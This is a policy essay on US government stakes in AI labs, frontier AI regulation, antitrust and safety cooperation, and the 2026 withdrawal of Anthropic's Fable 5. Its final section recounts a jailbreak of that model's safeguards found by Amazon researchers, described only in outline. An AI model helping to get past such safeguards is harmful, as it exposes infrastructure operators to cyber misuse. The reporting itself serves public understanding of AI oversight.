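A passive stake gives the government a share of a company's gains without a role in running it. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and by May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, Quartz (2026) reported. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Trump talked about the stake as an investor would, saying he "should have asked for more" and that he thought the government could sell its shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026).

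The government had plenty of influence over Intel before it owned any shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign, and the government paid for its stake with grants it had already awarded Intel.

A voting stake gives a government the ordinary rights of a shareholder. Ten percent of the votes can bring influence in a company with thousands of small shareholders, but brings very little in one whose founder holds a majority.

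A golden share lets its holder veto specified company decisions, regardless of how much the share is worth. US Steel gave the government one to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The government can use it to block plant closures and certain other decisions (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). According to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the government has already used it to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The golden share pays the government nothing, but it gives the government more control over US Steel than it has over Intel, where it holds $50 billion of stock.

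A golden share in a lab could let officials veto the publication of model weights or a sale to foreign owners. It would be less useful if they wanted the lab to do something new. During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to drop limits it already had, so the government would have had nothing to veto. Officials would have needed the power to give orders, which full ownership provides, along with the power to replace the lab's leadership.

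### The proposals of 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters he was considering an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Miami Herald, *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*). Officials had already held preliminary talks with AI executives about companies voluntarily handing over shares, and the returns might go to households as dividends. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. Trump expected people to like AI better if they profited from it. This mattered to him politically because many of his own supporters distrusted the industry, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

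Sanders wanted the public to have power over the companies as well as money from them. In his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published four days before Trump's remarks, he called for voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. On June 18 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centers, computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics. Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving the government half of every class of the company's stock. Google and other companies with both AI and non-AI businesses would have to separate them within 90 days.

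A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate approval, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The directors chosen by the commission would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even if that reduced profits.

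Each year, Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, puts the first payments at more than $1,000 per person. That would take about $350 billion a year in cash. It is unclear where the money would come from, because the bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise it, and fast-growing companies often pay little or nothing in dividends.

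The bill was unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. A new version would need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses.

In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. That stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Altman's idea was for all the leading AI companies to contribute 5 percent, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a source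 who told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

In an interview on September 28, Trump was still undecided about taking government shares in the frontier labs. He said he would not nationalize them, but when the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

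### What 5 percent of Anthropic would buy

Anthropic's plan for going public shows how little control a shareholder might get. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of stock and separates voting power from profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on most matters | Yes |
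| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Class A shares together carry 49.9 percent of the vote on most matters, so if the government owned 5 percent of them, it would have about 2.5 percent of the vote. Its share of the vote would be slightly higher if it held 5 percent of the whole company in Class A stock, because Class N shares don't vote. If a fifth of all the shares were Class N, for example, 5 percent of the company would be 6.25 percent of Class A and carry about 3.1 percent of the vote.

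| Government holding | Votes on most matters |
|---|---|
| Any number of Class N shares | 0% |
| 5% of Class A | 2.5% |
| 20% of Class A | 10.0% |
| All of Class A | 49.9% |
| Half of every class, as in Sanders's bill | 50.0% |

Even if the government owned every Class A share, the founders would outvote it by 50.1 percent to 49.9. Its votes would matter more when a majority of the founders couldn't agree, because their share then votes in the same proportions as Class A, and 5 percent of Class A would count for 5 percent of the total vote. The founders' share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

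The trust would still elect most of the board, which chooses the chief executive. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October its four members included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. A government that wanted to change Anthropic's leadership would probably gain more from one sympathetic trustee than from 5 percent of the stock. It would face a similar obstacle at OpenAI, whose 2025 restructuring gave a nonprofit foundation the power to appoint the company's directors.

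Sanders's bill would override company charters. Read literally, it would make Anthropic issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share and give both to the government. The government would then have half of the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes and half of Class A's 49.9 percent, or exactly half in total. It could block any motion and could pass one with the support of a single small shareholder. The trust would share its power over the board equally with the government's commission, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie. The bill predates Anthropic's filing, so its drafters may not have considered single-share classes.

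### Sharing the gains

Supporters of public shareholdings argue that Americans should profit from AI because they helped create it. Sanders's bill describes AI as a public resource built from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. Some AI companies share this goal. According to the bill's findings, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund to help "distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably."

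How much money a government shareholding would provide depends heavily on its size. At their mid-2026 valuations, 5 percent of OpenAI and 5 percent of Anthropic would together have been worth about $91 billion. If a fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, as Sanders proposes for his much larger fund, each American would get about $13 a year. The shares could become far more valuable if the labs build AGI and it replaces much human work. The stake would then act as a kind of insurance, because it would pay the most when people had lost the most income.

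The government can also share the gains by taxing them. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations to public ownership. Taxes raise money without giving officials votes in a company. Thierer sees this as an advantage, while Sanders sees it as a defect.

### Labs as public agencies

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should rescue the two labs by taking full public ownership if investors abandon them. They think this could happen because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their lead within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good.

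They would divide each lab in two. The researchers and product developers would work in something like a national laboratory, under congressional oversight. The data centers would become regulated utilities with local or regional owners, much like water and power companies. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

In this plan, Schneier and his co-author want public agencies to make AI useful to society and to give up on replacing people with AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted his government project to build AGI first. A government could therefore nationalize both labs and stop competing to build AGI.

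Anthropic's rapid revenue growth makes the proposal's condition seem far from being met, although revenue isn't profit. Pay is a more serious problem. If Google or another private lab survived the crash, it could outbid the government for the best researchers, and the government's models would soon become obsolete. Schneier and his co-author accept that some staff would leave, but doubt that the remaining labs could still afford such high salaries.

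### Objections to a government shareholder

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, opposes government ownership because he fears what officials would do with the models. Ma reports that Sacks warned nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He predicted that a government-controlled AI could rewrite history, spy on Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Thierer also fears that officials would interfere with what AI systems tell people. He also objects to small stakes and "partnerships", and cites the Illinois steel plant as an example of what a special share lets politicians do.

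Fears of state control apply much more to a golden share or half the votes than to 2.5 percent of the votes, which would not be enough to change a chatbot's answers. Officials can also put pressure on a lab without owning any of it, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic, so refusing all shareholdings would remove only one of the government's means of interfering.

A government that owns shares may also go easy on the companies it regulates. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If a new safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion lab by a tenth, a government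 with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion on paper. The loss would be tiny relative to the federal budget, but a president who boasts about the government's return on Intel might not want to explain it.

The Treasury already has a larger interest in the labs' success than a 5 percent stake would give it, because the federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of profits. But every profitable company pays that tax, so the Treasury gains little when one lab takes customers from another. If the government owned shares in only one lab, it would profit from harming that lab's rivals.

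If the government had owned part of OpenAI when it blacklisted Anthropic and turned to OpenAI instead, Anthropic could have argued that officials were trying to raise the value of the government's stake, and the government would have had trouble disproving it. Equal stakes in all the leading labs, as Altman reportedly suggested, would reduce this conflict of interest but still give the government a reason to protect those labs from startups and free models.

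Sanders's bill includes some safeguards. The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies, and Congress could not spend the fund's money on rescuing a failing company. The commission would also have to publish its votes at least quarterly. But these rules depend on commissioners who can resist the president, and Supreme Court rulings since 2020 have weakened legal limits on the president's power to fire such officials.

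### Wide ownership as protection from the state

Bostrom (2025) wants many people and governments to own shares in AI labs, partly so that no government will seize the labs. In the model he proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one or more private companies develop AGI and sell shares around the world. Foreign governments can invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government still regulates the companies and can block unsafe products, but it promises not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreign investors to sell. The companies might also spread their data centers across several countries to make seizure harder.

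Bostrom expects wealthy and powerful shareholders to defend the companies' property rights because their own money is at stake. Rival countries might also feel less need to race if they could buy a share of the first AGI. He considers the current system a rough approximation of his model, so the model would be easier to adopt than a new international organization.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American government project. He compares their Gini coefficients, which are 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient at 0.90–0.92 for global stock ownership. It would be about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned. The comparison describes the distribution of profits better than that of power. Anyone with enough money could buy Anthropic's Class A shares,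 for example, but the founders and the trust would keep the deciding votes. Bostrom's model allows founders to hold shares with extra votes, though ideally both profits and votes would be spread widely.

Wide ownership would probably discourage a government from taking shares without paying. It would do less to prevent a purchase at a good price, which many shareholders might welcome. It also wouldn't stop officials from taking over particular decisions without buying or seizing shares. A president could still use the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic even though American and foreign investors had billions of dollars in the company. Bostrom's promises would have to cover such orders as well as formal expropriation, and a frightened government could break them.

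### Which end states are compatible with a stake?

A small stake without special rights is compatible with every end state except nationalization, because it doesn't change who makes the important decisions. Bostrom opposes nationalization, but his model allows the host government to buy stock. If the government bought 5 percent of OpenAI on the terms it accepted at Intel, forecasters would have little reason to change their predictions.

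A golden share would reveal more about the government's role. A veto over foreign sales would fit the defense-contractor model, in which owners run the business within limits that protect the military's supply. A veto over releases would resemble a regulator's power to block them, but it would apply to one company rather than the whole industry, so it would no longer be arm's-length regulation. Half the votes, as in Sanders's bill, would create something close to a public-private consortium, since neither side could act without some support from the other. Nationalization would require a clear majority of the votes and control of the board, which the government could not get at Anthropic by buying ordinary shares.

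Large public shareholdings could also make company dominance more likely. If every American received $1,000 a year from a fund of AI stocks, voters would have a reason to oppose rules that lowered the labs' share prices. Sanders's commission would have the votes to restrain the companies, but it might anger the public whenever it did so.

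## Can AI labs stay private under arm's-length regulation?

Most airlines, banks and drug makers in the United States are private, but they follow detailed government rules about what they sell and how they make it. According to the arm's-length forecast, AI labs will be in the same position when one of them builds AGI.

Under arm's-length regulation, the labs would keep their private owners and directors. The government would act through published rules that apply to every company above some threshold, and a lab could ask a court to overturn a decision that broke those rules. Without these conditions, almost any outcome short of a takeover could count as regulation. A law that made every frontier model pass a test before release would meet them, but a secret order to one lab would not, nor would a private warning from the White House that the lab was afraid to ignore.

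### Why governments might leave the labs alone

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for expecting gradual change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products, getting people to use them, and reorganizing institutions around them. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. If AI spreads the same way, existing regulators will have time to adapt, and officials may never feel the panic that Aschenbrenner expected to lead to a government project. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted hands, since that would concentrate power and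 create single points of failure.

The labs' soaring revenue is consistent with slow adoption, because a company can buy a chatbot long before it reorganizes its work. The slow-adoption argument is weaker for hacking. If an intelligence agency receives a model that finds software flaws, it can use the model within days, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect the government to stay out of most of a lab's business, but it gives little reason to think the government will ignore the lab's most dangerous model.

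Cost also deters the US government from nationalizing the labs. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay owners for property it takes, and at mid-2026 valuations OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion, close to two years of US military spending. Once the labs list their shares, pension funds and small savers would also object to a low price.

The Constitution also limits what a president can do without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. The ruling would help a lab fight a seizure only if Congress had not authorized it.

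Competition among labs reduces the government's need to own any of them, since it can usually buy from another. Adam Thierer, in his essay for the R Street Institute, adds that officials responsible for an industry tend to protect its existing companies. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the board, and Kahn concluded that it should be abolished. Thierer uses the example to argue against nationalization, but the airlines the board protected were private, so it applies at least as well to licensing.

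### The rules that already exist

California, New York and the European Union have laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. The table summarizes their main terms.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | All general-purpose models, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ operations |
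| Companies with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any developer of a model above the higher threshold |
| Main disclosures | A public safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar, plus registration with a state office | Technical documents for regulators and a public summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code |
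| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the reports California requires must give a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include the results of their tests for catastrophic risks and say whether outsiders took part. Companies publish the California reports on their websites but send the EU's comparable disclosures directly to regulators. A regulator can see trade secrets that a company would never publish, but voters and rival labs can't check what the regulator does with them.

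New York's law is close to California's but gives officials more room to add rules. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, so a lab might not have to report the same incident twice.

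Illinois's SB 315 resembles both laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will need a standard to check the labs against. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the labs already have internal safety procedures but no common written standard that an outsider could use to inspect them (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026).

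California and the EU differ far more in their penalties than in the disclosures they require. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion on Anthropic's estimated revenue for 2026, and the European Commission can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. A lab that wanted to break the rules would have much more to fear from the EU than from California, although bad publicity and lawsuits might hurt it more than any American fine.

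### The federal campaign against state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to discourage states from regulating AI. A president can't repeal state laws, so he told federal agencies to attack them indirectly. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the laws it considered "onerous" and was told to withhold certain broadband grants from states that had them. Lawfare puts the pool of money at more than $21 billion and describes several disputes over its legality.

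So far the order has had its clearest effect in Colorado, the only state whose AI law it criticized by name. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to overturn the law, which requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The law firm Proskauer says this appears to be the first time since the order that the federal government has tried to void a state AI law. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

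Trump's order hasn't stopped states from regulating frontier models. California's law took effect a few weeks after he signed the order, New York completed its own in March, and Illinois followed in July. Other states may have held back for fear of losing broadband money, but that would be harder to observe.

Congress could override state AI laws directly. A House draft in June proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, in July. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these had become law by the November midterms, and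 any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse.

Replacing state laws with a federal one would be compatible with the forecast, since the labs would still be private companies under general rules. The forecast would be less likely to hold if state laws were removed without a federal replacement. Officials would then have no law to use in an emergency and would have to improvise, and improvised measures usually single out one company.

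### A federal tester or an industry regulator?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give the main oversight role to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models (called CAISI until September). Once the center had enough staff and equipment, every developer of a highly capable model would have to let it test the model before release. The center could recommend changes but not block the release. The company would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response. If the center missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants yearly outside audits and a federal law that overrides state rules on the same risks.

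Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different design in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). These bodies' rules have the force of law, and a company can appeal a decision to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

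| | OpenAI's blueprint | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | A federal agency | A standards body, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who pays? | Mostly taxpayers | Mostly the AI industry |
| Is testing compulsory? | Yes, once the agency is ready | No at first, then yes once the tests have proved effective |
| What happens if a model does badly? | The lab may release it but must explain why | Once testing is compulsory, the lab may not release it in the US |
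| Who could slow down AI development? | Elected officials | The standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs |

OpenAI's design depends heavily on how good the federal testers are. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) warns that Congress might cancel the state laws years before the center had reliable tests to replace them. The deadline would then let labs release models that no one had finished checking. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the center at least $84 million a year. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million each per year, so $84 million would pay for about 84 of them, with nothing left for computers.

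An industry-funded body could afford more testers, but it might be reluctant to annoy the companies that fund it. FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that FINRA labeled no brokerages as high-risk in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A former head of enforcement at FINRA also thought its fines were low enough for some large firms to treat as a cost of doing business.

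Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy researchers, offer a more constructive critique in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. They compare labs that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Under their proposal, only non-industry money would fund decisions about what counts as "safe," labs would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the tests. Labs would also have to commit both money and access to their models, including those used only internally, for several years, so that they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result.

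Their proposal would make the evaluators more independent of the labs, but they might still not be independent of the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, and Gadinis concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. A president who disliked a lab could pressure or replace the head of CAISSI. Under OpenAI's plan, that president could get an unfavorable report from the center but couldn't use the center to stop a release. In June, Anthropic proposed a system based on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse releases that fail its tests. That would offer more protection against dangerous models, but a president could also abuse it to block a political enemy's model.

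Thomas thinks a private board solves part of this problem because the president can't fire its members. He would give independent members a small majority, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and require candidates to win support from both groups. A federal agency would still have to approve the board's rules, so the president would keep some influence. This is probably the better design to assume when forecasting arm's-length regulation, though it would be a poor one if the labs came to dominate the board.

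The White House was reviewing a version of the FINRA plan in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. In mid-September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." That is roughly the opposite of arm's-length regulation, which is supposed to work the same way whoever is president.

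### When safety cooperation looks like a cartel

Competition helps keep the labs private, but it also discourages each lab from slowing down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, according to Fist and colleagues. The labs can't simply arrange this among themselves, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade.

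Labs can share a method for testing models with little antitrust risk. But if two labs agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court might treat the agreement as competitors limiting supply, and good intentions would be a poor defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding competitively. The engineers argued that price competition led to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

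On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs will probably need more evidence than similar public statements, since executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. Companies also have broad protection when they jointly ask the government to regulate them. But even a weak case can lead a lab's lawyers to cancel a meeting about safety.

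Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute wouldn't fully protect the labs, because customers can bring their own suits and win triple damages. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" for cooperation on safety, and Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception into the law that creates the industry regulator. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act's protection for voluntary agreements.

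Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have reason to be cautious, since companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could also keep prices high or shut out a startup. An exemption broad enough to allow a long slowdown would need close government supervision, and the labs would start to resemble members of a public-private consortium.

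### What happens when the product is a weapon?

Ordinary product regulation relies on a regulator being able to explain its decisions in public and a company being able to challenge them in court. Both become difficult if a test shows that a model can disable an enemy's power grid. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's examinations of brokers have never produced information that was a national security asset. An AI regulator would produce such information regularly, and with early access to every lab's models it would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets." Much of its work would have to be secret, and judges tend to defer to the government on secret matters, as two of the three judges did in Anthropic's case in Washington.

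Existing laws mostly cover what a lab must do before it sells a model to the public, not what a government may do when it wants the model for its own use. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

Officials have already been quick to go beyond general rules. Thomas recounts that in summer 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. The Institute for Law & AI sees the Fable incident as a reason to pass a statute. It argues that officials will act on dangerous models anyway, and that a statute would at least make them do so openly.

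Rules that apply to sales have another gap, because a lab might use AGI for its own research long before selling it. California requires large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety tests too. That would close much of the gap, but it would also bring inspectors into the lab's most valuable research, which is hard to describe as arm's-length regulation.

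Supporters of regulation can reply that other dangerous industries have stayed private. The government certifies Boeing's airliners under public rules, for example, and buys its fighters under secret contracts. But aviation regulators also depend on the companies' expertise, sometimes too much. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators are likely to depend on the labs at least as heavily, because methods for testing models are much less mature than those for aircraft.

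Banks can remain privately owned even though examiners keep their findings confidential and regulators can seize a failing bank and sell it, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The law sets out these emergency powers in advance and applies them to every insured bank. A similar law could let officials take temporary control of a lab that had lost control of its model. But regulators can measure a bank's capital and losses, while there is no accepted measure of how close a lab is to disaster. A president could therefore more easily invent an emergency at a lab.

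Biotechnology is the most encouraging precedent for private labs. American companies may work with anthrax or Ebola if they register with the government, accept inspections and have their staff pass security checks. Smallpox is so dangerous that only two laboratories in the world may keep it, one belonging to the US government and one to Russia's. Governments took custody of one virus and left the industry in private hands. They might also take custody of a few AI models and leave the labs free to sell the rest.

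The comparison fails in one important way, because drug companies don't need smallpox to make money, while a lab's most dangerous model is often its newest and most valuable product. The restricted list would also have to change constantly, since a model with exceptional hacking ability this year would be ordinary by next year. A lab whose best model was always on the list would still belong to its shareholders, but it would need permission to sell the product they had invested in. Whether that counted as arm's-length regulation would depend on whether officials applied a published test or negotiated a separate deal each time.

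## Does the US government already decide which models are released?

No American law requires an AI company to get a license before it releases a model. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best public model, and in July OpenAI waited for officials' approval before fully launching its own. The White House gained considerable release authority (the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is available) in about three months, without a vote in Congress.

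### A lab restricts its own model

In April, Anthropic decided for itself that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain critical software. OpenAI ran a similar program, Daybreak, and each lab chose its own partners.

The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic had thereby accepted the central premise behind state control, that some models are too dangerous to launch like ordinary products. A company can accept that premise and still want to decide for itself how to release its models. But the partners could repair their systems while everyone else stayed exposed, so officials had an obvious interest in who the partners were.

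In May, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (now CAISSI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the center evaluate all five companies' models before release and keep studying them afterwards, but the labs still decided what to release.

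### The June 2 order

Trump almost signed an executive order on frontier models in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had already invited AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing. According to R Street, the president had dropped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China.

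The order he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model is above the threshold. If it is, it becomes a "covered frontier model."
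3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defenses.

The order relies on secret tests of only hacking ability, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas it can check for itself whether a model meets SB 53's computing power threshold. A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would fall outside the order's process. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer.

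The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," but only for the new process. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and a third prevents companies from using the order as grounds for a lawsuit. Officials could therefore keep the process voluntary and still use those powers against a lab that didn't cooperate.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order had no penalties for labs that stayed out. They warned only that such labs might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The government used a much stronger measure ten days after Trump signed the order.

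### Three days of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, went on general sale. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials hadn't objected. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who said officials had made clear that this release would be the first test of the new order.

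Two days later, Amazon called officials about a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found in Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called too. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down and didn't explain the threat.

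At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, even one working in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks said that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had not refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

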